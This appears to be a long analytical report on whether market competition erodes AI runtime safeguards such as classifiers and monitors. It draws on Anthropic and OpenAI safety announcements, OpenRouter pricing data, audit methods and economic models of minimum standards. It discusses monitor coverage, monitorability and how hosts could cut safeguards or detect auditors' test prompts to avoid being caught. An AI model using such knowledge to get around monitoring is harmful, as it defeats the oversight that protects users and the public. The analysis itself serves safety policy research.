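On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published essays within hours of each other calling for limits on AI development. News coverage presented the essays together, but only Amodei announced a new shift of resources to safety, and most of that shift didn't concern runtime safeguards.

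Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 others. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

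Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improved. This measure, the closest to runtime spending, received less attention. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly".

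The table separates the announced measures by whether they would add computing each time someone uses a product.

| Measure | What it affects | Added computing per use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves staff to safety work | Research, security and engineering | None directly |
| Anthropic trains its next model later | Development schedule | None |
| Anthropic holds back some models until misuse detection improves | Runtime safeguards | Possibly, after release |
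| Anthropic assesses the monitorability of major new algorithms before using them in training | How well future monitors work | Possibly, if it rejects a more efficient design |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Internal use | None |
| OpenAI publishes its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Comparison between companies | None |

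Moving staff to safeguards could even reduce runtime spending, as Anthropic's engineers had already reduced it for the company's jailbreak classifiers. The number of people working on safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the safeguards use.

Assessing how new algorithms affect monitorability could matter more in the long run. If Anthropic rejected an efficient design because it made models harder to monitor, every answer its models gave would take more compute (the "monitorability tax"), even without an additional monitor.

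In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared standards under which companies could pass certain levels of capability only with sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability. Altman added in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term. Neither text specifies how much computing monitoring should use or how much it should cover.

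In the essay, Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. They would benefit from rules that also slowed their rivals, so they have a reason to emphasise how much the pause hurt OpenAI. But the claim is plausible. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei making a similar point about his own delay: leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead.

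In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can lead companies to cut safety but argues that it can also lead them to strengthen it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

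Competition for staff could help protect monitors, because employees can see things that customers can't. An engineer who knows that a company has halved a monitor's coverage may object or leave. But job candidates choose between companies largely on what is public, so the pressure is likely to be strongest for published research and well-known policies. A monitor's sampling rate is neither, and Amodei doesn't give an example of competition for staff leading a rival to spend more on runtime safeguards.

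It is also unclear whether investors rewarded Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound from a fall the week before, and one day's price change is not enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of everything else investors learned.

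### What a handful of cases can establish

Anthropic's account of Claude Code shows that a company with a strong safety reputation will cut deliberation for speed, and that customers can get it to reverse that decision. The account is credible because Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a mistake. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is weaker. Wired's source may well be right that the router reduced daily use, but the source is unnamed, and the account includes no figures that outsiders can check and can't show whether the loss of users drove OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's own explanation is on the record and comes with published test scores, but it also omits how much money the change saved.

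The known cases are also a biased sample, because some cuts are much easier to discover than others. Suppose the public learns of 90% of large cuts to deliberation but only 5% of cuts to monitors. If companies had weakened monitors 20 times, there would be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none of these cases. The lack of a known example is therefore only weak evidence that companies haven't weakened monitors.

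All the cases come from two companies with large revenues and much public attention, not from small firms that run open models on thin margins. A small firm like that could switch off a classifier without telling anyone, and its customers would notice only a slightly faster service.

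## Market data on what buyers pay for and what they can check

Competition can weaken runtime safeguards if buyers favor low prices and short waits but can't see which safeguards they are getting. Buyers respond strongly to price when several companies run the same freely available model, because they can switch without changing anything else. But many pay several times more for the leading models to get better results. Buyers can't see most monitors, though they notice when a classifier refuses their requests.

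### Prices for a given capability

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models from many sellers. They found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives a much smaller drop for the same capability, about 90% in its first 16 months. A price falling steadily by a factor of 1,000 over two years would drop 99% in 16 months, so the two figures probably measure different things.

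Text-processing prices fell 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Morningstar data cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Customers spent much of the saving on better models. During 2025, the average price they paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

Falling prices put pressure on spending on safeguards when they fall faster than costs, as in a price war. If better chips and software reduce the price, the serving cost and the cost of safeguards by the same proportion, the provider's margin stays the same. In 2025, this pressure was mainly a risk for companies hosting open models. Weighted by use, prices for open models changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models, whose developers control who may sell them.

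By 2026, closed models were getting cheaper too. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Claude Opus prices fell 20% in September.

### How demand responds to price

Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from 32,539 daily observations of companies hosting open models. Leaving out some terms, their preferred equation is:

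log(tokens) = −1.11 × log(price) − 0.13 × log(latency) + …

The omitted terms control for the host's speed and the length of text it accepts. They also control for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affects a model on a given day, such as a surge of interest. The estimate therefore comes from comparing hosts of the same model as their prices change.

At an elasticity of −1.11, a host that lowers its price by 10% processes about 12% more tokens. The 95% range is wide, from roughly −0.7 to −1.5. The next table applies the central estimate to a host that drops a safeguard and lowers its price in proportion to the computing it saves.

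| Overhead of the dropped safeguard | Price cut | Predicted rise in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 22% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 57% |

The extra traffic brings in little extra money because each token now sells for less. Suppose a host charged $10 per million tokens and paid $5 for serving and $1 for the safeguard. Dropping the safeguard and passing on the saving to undercut its rivals would raise its profit by about 2%. Dropping it without telling customers and keeping the old price would raise profit by 25%, from $4 to $5 per million tokens.

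Customers probably respond more strongly to price over a longer period. A seller facing an elasticity of −1.11 would maximise its profit by charging about ten times its cost, which is hard to imagine when more than 20 companies sell the same model. Customers who don't switch within days may switch within months, and a host with high costs would then have to cut something to keep them.

Software may also account for part of the measured response. OpenRouter's customers can choose a host themselves or let its routing program choose, and the program takes price into account. Losing traffic hurts a host just as much when a program makes the choice, and a program that compares prices doesn't factor in safeguards unless someone has set it up to do so.

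Across models, the link between price and use looks much weaker. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This is a correlation, and better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate was only −0.55 before they accounted for differences between models.

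### The cost of making customers wait

Latency matters less than price in the same data. Halving the time to first token is associated with about 9% more use, and halving the price with more than twice as much use. If a blocking input check lengthened the wait from 0.8 seconds to 1 second, the host would lose about 3% of its traffic.

A blocking output check could reduce traffic far more. In the earlier example, giving up streaming delayed the first visible word from 1 second to 8.5 seconds. The same elasticity implies a loss of about 24% of traffic. This is a rough guess, because hosts' latency rarely changes that much from one day to the next. The potential loss helps explain why Amazon's service checks answers in chunks by default.

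The true effect of waiting may be larger than the estimate. Hosts slow down when they are busy, so a popular host can have both high latency and high use, which would hide some of the customers' dislike of delay. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, and nearly half of the recent use was for programming. A coding agent can work in the background, while someone using a chat window has to wait for the reply. ChatGPT may have lost daily users because of slower replies when OpenAI introduced its router.

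### Buyers who pay more for better models

Buyers must care about more than price, because open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores but still account for a minority of use on OpenRouter. Their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss some differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation.

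More recent figures from Vercel, a developer platform, show a similar split. According to Yeni Şafak, open models processed more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers kept paying for Claude where they thought it was worth the money. The Toulouse economists' pricing model predicts this kind of division, with proprietary companies lowering prices mainly for customers between those who choose open models and those who stay with proprietary ones.

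The leading companies can therefore afford some safeguards, but buyers who pay for better code aren't necessarily paying for safety. Buyers also don't always pick an expensive model for serious work. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation but only $0.16 for legal work, about the same as for translation.

Buyers of expensive models also move quickly to newer ones. None of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in December 2025 existed in February of that year, and Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. For a company in this position, delaying a release by two months to improve a safeguard could easily cost more than running a safeguard with 1% overhead for the model's whole life.

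### Business customers and Anthropic's 30-day rule

Business customers' concern for the security of their own data can work against monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. Many companies were used to providers keeping nothing. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers objected on social media. Anthropic had warned that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

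OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, according to Metz. Anthropic changed its own retention rule in November after developing a new system with more than 100 customers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of an attack, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the data.

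Anthropic kept the monitor but gave up much of its ability to act on the findings. That may make little difference if an outsider has stolen a customer's account, since the customer will want to stop the attack, but it matters more if the attacker works for the customer. The pressure in this case came from demand for privacy and had little to do with the price of the models or the computing cost of the scans.

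The original rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi gives several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, including Fable's data-retention problems, unpopular Opus models and the strength of Astra. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed.

### Why buyers notice refusals but not monitors

Customers notice a classifier mainly when it blocks something they want to do. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strict biology classifiers refuse a significant number of harmless requests. He added that "competitors sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". Amodei was defending his company's record and had reason to stress what it gives up for safety, but his claim about competitors is believable because a biologist can easily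 compare how often two products refuse.

A low average refusal rate can hide such a problem. If biology requests made up 0.5% of traffic (an invented share) and all the refusals were of biology requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in ten of them.

The benefit is much harder to see. When a monitor finds nothing wrong, the customer receives the same text that an unmonitored model would have written. If the monitor stops 0.05% of ordinary answers, a customer who sends 100 requests has about a 5% chance of seeing one stopped. A customer who does see this may not know whether a classifier stopped the answer or the model itself refused. If a monitor only alerts the provider's staff, the customer sees no sign of it.

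Buyers can't learn much from response times either. In 14% of Demirer and colleagues' observations, a host had more than five times the latency of the fastest host of the same model, so buyers couldn't distinguish half a second of safety checking from ordinary variation.

### Audits that test which model a host runs

Researchers have developed audits for a related kind of cheating, in which a host advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of swapping the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The swap would cut computing by about 83%, far more than dropping any of the safeguards measured earlier. A host could also serve a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

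Some of these swaps are now fairly easy to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test based on how likely the advertised model would be to write the answers a buyer receives. Cheating is hardest to detect when the host mixes a few substituted answers in with genuine ones. When 10% of answers came from another model, 400 requests were enough to detect it at least 70% of the time in 14 of 16 settings, and at least 96% of the time in 12. With 1,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, 400 requests would cost $2.80 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices.

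The audit was least effective at detecting substituted answers when they came from the previous release of the advertised model. With one host, increasing the number of requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62% on one set of tests and from 69% to 93% on another. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with more requests or a larger share of substituted answers.

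An audit of this kind would miss the removal of a monitor, because the same model still writes the answers. It is more likely to detect changes to the model itself. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers jailbroken and further-trained models as well as quantized and replaced ones, so a similar audit might catch a host that had weakened a model's trained refusals. It could also detect a cut in deliberation if the cut changed the answers enough.

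To find a missing classifier, an auditor would have to send prompts that should trigger it but that the model would answer. For an open model, the auditor can find such prompts by running a private copy. Suppose a classifier with full coverage blocks all 50 prompts in a test. If the host reduced coverage to 90%, the chance that all 50 would still be blocked is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Even a cut of this size would therefore be easy to catch, unless the host recognised the auditor's prompts and checked them more carefully. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns that hosts could do the same with benchmark questions.

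A non-blocking monitor is harder to test from outside. A customer could stage misbehaviour and see whether an alert arrives, but only if the provider sends alerts to customers. Anthropic's new system does, so a bank that uses Fable could in principle run this test.

### Open-weight models without the developer's classifiers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough hardware can download and host the model. Its learned refusals come with the download, but classifiers and monitors are separate programs that a host has to install and pay to run. For example, OpenAI publishes a classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard, but downloading gpt-oss doesn't install it.

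Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, most of the new ones serving open models. Fourteen open models each had at least ten hosts. OpenRouter's pages let customers compare hosts' prices, latency and data-retention policies, which gives hosts a reason to improve them. The pages don't show how good a host's classifier is, so a host with a good one has to tell customers about it some other way.

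The pressure is greatest for small models, where a separate classifier can add the 50% overhead in the table above. A host that dropped the classifier and passed on the saving could offer the same model at two-thirds of the price and expect about 57% more traffic.

A host may reasonably omit classifiers when its customers run their own safety checks. A company that builds a medical app, for example, may run checks designed for patients and not need a general filter from the host. But a host often can't tell whether its customers run such checks, and the people who use the app can't tell whether anyone does.

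### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before going public, presents safety partly as a competitive risk. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers and monitoring systems may become outdated, that attackers may get around them, and that someone may accidentally disable them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

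Weak safeguards can also cost a company money. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, in The New Republic, quotes a passage on how safety incidents could force Anthropic to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense". An investor could take this as a reason to spend more on safeguards, and the warning about slower progress as a reason to spend less.

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages don't show how likely Anthropic thinks each outcome is. The filing also has to appeal to investors. Thezvi thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety.

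Anthropic's finances give it the strongest incentive to cut runtime safeguards when demand exceeds its computing capacity, which is also when the most people are using the product. Since late 2025, the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak, and it must pay much of this regardless of demand. Its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use. Dropping a safeguard therefore saves very little when chips would otherwise sit idle. But when customers want more than Anthropic can serve, removing a safeguard with a 20% overhead would free enough computing to sell 20% more.

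## Economic models of safety under competition

According to economic theory, buyers won't pay for a safeguard they can't see, so competition can remove it even if they want it. It is less clear whether a minimum safety standard would help. Two recent models of AI supply chains differ on whether a weak standard can make products less safe, and in both, safety is a one-time expense rather than a cost of each use.

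### Quality that buyers can't see

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of the best cars don't sell. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

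In Akerlof's numerical example, quality x ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale. At a price p of up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality of p or less will sell, and the average quality on sale is p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth:

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

The average car for sale is always worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody buys. At prices above 2, all owners would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

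The result assumes that buyers can't inspect the cars and that sellers can't prove quality by other means, such as a guarantee. It also assumes that each car's quality is fixed. But a company that hosts AI models can choose the quality of its service, so it can drop a safeguard and stay in the market.

Suppose a safeguard costs a host 80 cents per million tokens and every buyer would pay an extra dollar for it (both figures are invented). If half of all hosts run it and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay any host an extra 50 cents. A host that drops the safeguard saves 80 cents and can still charge the same price. As more hosts do this, the extra amount buyers will pay falls towards zero. Eventually no host runs the safeguard, although it was worth 20 cents more to buyers than it cost.

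### When a minimum standard helps

A law could require every host to run the safeguard. Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), showed that quality tends to deteriorate whenever sellers know more about it than buyers, and that a minimum standard improves welfare in some of these markets. In his model, better sellers have better opportunities elsewhere but receive the same price as everyone else. A standard excludes the worst sellers, which raises average quality and therefore the price buyers will pay, but it also removes a cheaper product that some buyers were happy with.

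Suppose 70% of buyers value the safeguard at $1.20 and the rest at 10 cents. If everyone has to pay 80 cents for it, the first group gains 40 cents each and the second loses 70 cents each, so the average buyer gains 7 cents. If the groups were the same size, the average buyer would lose 15 cents. If the safeguard cost 4 cents, both groups would gain. This fits the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's model, which lists a low cost of providing quality among the conditions in which licensing helps.

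The case for a standard also depends on which sellers provide the best quality. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that hidden quality generally causes a lemons problem. But he found that if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs, quality isn't necessarily too low and licensing isn't always desirable. Something similar may apply to AI companies with good engineers. Anthropic's newer classifiers use far less computing power than its older ones, with no sign that they are less secure.

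Leland also found that when an industry sets its own standard, the standard is likely to be too high, since a strict one can keep out competitors. A large AI company whose classifiers add 1% to its computing could gain from a rule that adds 50% to the costs of a rival with a small model. Leading companies may still propose sensible safety standards, but regulators should check how much those standards would cost everyone else.

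Certification would leave buyers with more choice. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) describes a process that "unravels from the top down". The best sellers get certified because they don't want buyers to treat them as average. This lowers the average quality of the uncertified sellers, so the best of those have a reason to get certified too. But the certifier of a runtime safeguard would have to keep checking it, because a host can pass the test and reduce coverage the next day.

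### A condition for a safeguard to survive

The following condition combines these ideas. It is a simple illustration, not a result from the economic literature. A seller keeps a safeguard if:

s·c ≤ q·v + L

The left side is the cost of the safeguard, which is the overhead s times the serving cost c. On the right, q is the share of buyers who can verify the safeguard, v is the extra they would pay for it, and L is what the seller expects to save in legal liability and reputational damage. c, v and L are all per million tokens.

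With a serving cost of $4 and buyers who would pay an extra dollar, the condition gives these results:

| Safety overhead | Cost of the safeguard | Share of buyers who must be able to verify it if L = 0 | The same share if L = $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.80 | 80% | 30% |
| 1% | $0.04 | 4% | 0% |

A safeguard that adds 1% to costs can survive with very little support from buyers, while one that adds 20% needs many informed buyers or a serious threat of lawsuits and scandals. Customers can rarely tell whether a monitor is running, so for most monitors the threat of lawsuits and scandals probably has to justify nearly the whole cost. Customers may even value a product less with a safeguard if they dislike the refusals or data storage that come with it.

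If a company processes 10 trillion tokens a year, and dropping the safeguard would raise its yearly risk of a $500 million scandal by one percentage point, the expected loss L is $5 million a year, or 50 cents per million tokens. The company would then keep the 1% safeguard but drop the 20% one unless enough buyers paid for it.

Part of L is the profit a company would lose if customers found out and left. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed how the threat of this loss can keep sellers honest without court enforcement. A seller has future profits to lose by cheating only if it earns more than its costs on each sale. A price war can therefore reduce L even if the law and the risk of discovery stay the same. The mechanism also depends on customers eventually noticing that they have been cheated, which they may never do if the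 missing safeguard was a monitor.

A safeguard costs a company more when customers want more than the company can serve, because it uses computing that the company could have sold. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and take $4 of computing to produce. A safeguard that adds 20% to the computing normally costs 80 cents per million tokens, but it costs $2 in lost sales when demand exceeds capacity. A company might therefore keep its safeguards most of the year and cut them when demand surges.

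Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, model a market in which random rises in cost lead some firms to cheat on their reputation for high quality. They found that when firms cheat, a minimum standard doesn't always benefit the buyers of high-quality products, although economists usually find that it does. Regulators who assume that AI companies' costs are steady could overlook the same problem.

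### Harms to people outside the sale

The condition includes harm to outsiders only if the seller ends up paying for some of it. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no contract with the company that made the agent, and the patients may not know which AI was involved. Suppose a safeguard prevents an average of $5 of harm to outsiders per million tokens, and courts and bad publicity make the seller bear 10% of such harm. Then L is 50 cents. If the safeguard costs 80 cents per million tokens, the seller would drop it, even though the harm it prevents is more than six times its cost.

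Many users are also outside the sale in this sense, including the patients who use a clinic's chatbot.

For very large harms, what the company can lose also limits L. A $500 million disaster would bankrupt a small host worth $5 million, so the host has no financial reason to care about the other $495 million. If it has a hundredth of the earlier company's traffic and the same risk per token, its L is half a cent per million tokens, too little to justify even the 1% safeguard. Its L would be the same if the disaster cost $50 billion.

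The condition also assumes that the seller cares only about profit. Some companies run safeguards because their owners or employees think they should, and OpenAI monitors its own training runs partly to protect itself. Such motives can keep a safeguard running when the condition fails, but they are less reliable among dozens of hosts that compete mainly on price.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

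An AI product often passes through two companies, one that trains a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as writing medical notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study how a minimum safety standard for one company affects the other. In their model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The first company then invests in the general model, and the second sees the result and decides whether to improve it further. The two share the revenue in fixed proportions. If either refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

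An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, gives formulas for a simple case in which safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Let u be the safety level the upstream company reaches, f the level of the finished product, and δ the upstream company's share of the revenue. With the remaining constants set to 1:

upstream profit = δf − u²

downstream profit = (1 − δ)f − (f − u)²

Revenue grows in proportion to the product's safety, but each further increase in safety costs a company more than the last. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no standard, the upstream company raises safety to 0.25 and the downstream company adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each company earns about 0.19.

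A law requiring the downstream company to deliver safety of at least 0.49, just below the 0.50 the two companies already achieve, would lower the product's safety to 0.49. The upstream company would invest nothing, because the downstream company would reach 0.49 alone rather than leave the market, even for a profit of only 0.005. The upstream company would keep half the revenue without spending anything, and its profit would rise to about 0.25.

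The formulas give larger effects for some other minimums:

| Minimum for the downstream company | Upstream investment | Safety of the product | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because by investing nothing the upstream company would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter at the bottom of that range. A minimum between 0.50 and 2 raises safety but leaves the downstream company with no profit. Above 2, both companies would lose money and leave the market.

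Laufer and colleagues call this drop in safety "backfiring". They prove that some weak standard will backfire in every version of their model with this type of cost, provided that the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation and that investing in one doesn't raise the cost of the other too much. The range of standards that backfire can be narrow, and in the simple case it is wider when the upstream company gets more of the revenue. A minimum standard that applies only to the upstream company never backfires.

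Legal safety minimums for both companies can make everyone better off. In the same example, if the upstream company has to reach 0.5 and the downstream company has to deliver 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a voluntary agreement to do this, because once the upstream company had invested, the downstream company would earn more by stopping at 0.75. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. It doesn't directly explain why rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic would ask for it, since the model covers a supplier and its customer, not two companies selling the same thing.

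The model's safety levels are in arbitrary units, so it can't show whether a real standard falls in the range where standards backfire. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes.

### How competition can raise safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing downstream firms. In one example, travel agencies use the same company's AI model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine.

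The provider first decides how much to spend on training the model to be safer. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit sold is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k and n measure how much safety training data the agency and the provider collect. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task. The constant a covers costs that more data can't reduce, b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β determines how quickly those accident costs fall.

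Safety therefore works like any other way of cutting costs. An agency with fewer accidents can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Each agency works out a target level of safety K and makes up whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ)

Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense. With five agencies selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's 0-to-1 similarity scale) and β = 1, his formulas give a target about 1.9 times that level.

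This compares agencies that compete with agencies that coordinate their investment. Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety. In the same example, each agency's target is about 20% lower with five agencies than with two, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. With many agencies, the provider may invest enough for all of them, and total safety can rise again.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because it bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training costs $10 million and saves each of five client agencies $3 million. The total saving is $15 million, but if the provider can capture only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $2.5 million. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but they negotiate separately.

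Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more with subscription fees than with fees per token, because a fee per token makes each sale more expensive for the agencies, so they use the model less. With equal bargaining power and the numbers above, the provider receives about 50 cents of each dollar of an agency's gain with subscriptions and about 35 cents with fees per token.

In this model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety but doesn't always increase it. Suppose the agencies' target is 100 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 40. If the law makes the provider supply 60, each agency cuts its own contribution from 60 to 40, and the total stays at 100. Only a minimum above 100 would make the finished products safer. But if the standard is too strict, the agencies may refuse to use the provider's AI model, or the provider may leave the market because it can no longer make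 a profit.

In Tsoy's model, if the law moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety investment doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. New fines encourage investment by making each accident more expensive, but they also discourage it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

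His model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. When he includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety investment can be higher or lower. Safer models cost less to use, so people use them more, and the total number of accidents that training can't prevent may rise.

### Why the two models disagree about backfiring

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model using simplified quadratic costs and not explicitly modeling downstream competition and bargaining. In practice, the difference depends on how the downstream company responds when its supplier does less, and on when the two agree on a price.

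In Laufer and colleagues' model, when there is no safety standard, the downstream company adds the same amount of safety however much the upstream company contributes. If the upstream company cuts its contribution by 0.1, the finished product is 0.1 less safe and brings in less revenue. A standard makes the downstream company make up the shortfall, up to the required level, which gives the upstream company a reason to contribute less. In Tsoy's model, the agencies make up the shortfall even without a standard. A minimum below their target doesn't change what they do, so it gives the provider no new reason to cut back.

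Setting the price after investment can also prevent backfiring. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue shares are set before anyone invests, so the upstream company still gets half the revenue when it leaves nearly all the work to its customer. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, so a worse AI model earns it a lower fee.

Suppose the companies in the earlier numerical example instead agree on a fixed fee after the upstream company has invested, and the fee splits the remaining profit equally. The downstream company then keeps all the revenue from any further safety it adds, so it adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. The upstream company still invests 0.25, so the product reaches 0.75 without a standard. No minimum below 0.75 would make the upstream company cut its investment, because the cut would reduce its fee by more than it saved.

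A large company that tests a model and then negotiates its own contract resembles Tsoy's agencies. A small developer that pays list prices is closer to the downstream company in Laufer and colleagues' model, at least until it can change providers. Backfiring is therefore more likely for small developers, particularly if they wouldn't add much safety on their own.

Both models also assume that the downstream company knows how much safety its supplier has provided. If the downstream company can't see that the supplier has weakened a safeguard, it can't compensate for the change or negotiate a lower price. The problem Akerlof described then arises between the two companies, before the product reaches its users.

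### When safety is a cost of every use

In Tsoy's model, safety investment consists of training data, which the company pays for once. The model also includes a cost per token, but this doesn't depend on how much the provider or the agencies spend on safety. Laufer and colleagues count filters as a safety investment, but the cost in their formulas depends only on the level of safety a company reaches, not on how many people use the product. Neither model treats safety as a share of the computing a product uses, as a minimum safety budget would.

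In Tsoy's model, a larger market encourages more safety training because the same training prevents accidents across more sales. With β equal to 1, quadrupling the market doubles each agency's safety target. If the cost of safety also grew with use, as it does for runtime safeguards, quadrupling the market would quadruple both the benefit and the cost, and the target would stay the same. Growth in AI use may therefore lead to better safety training without making runtime safeguards any more worthwhile.

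A provider can also cut a runtime safeguard after agreeing on a price. In Tsoy's model, the provider has already paid for safety training when negotiations start, and it can charge more because the agencies can count on the result. But a provider that promises to run a classifier can save money after signing the contract by checking less traffic. Agencies that expect this won't pay extra for the promise unless they can verify it or enforce it in court. If the law holds the provider liable for accidents rather than the agencies, the provider has a reason to keep the classifier running after agreeing on the fee.

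Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing how much they invest in safety. This result is less reassuring for runtime safeguards that cost money on every request, because a provider that drops one can permanently undercut the others. If customers can't see the difference, a provider that keeps the safeguard has to accept a lower margin or drop it too.

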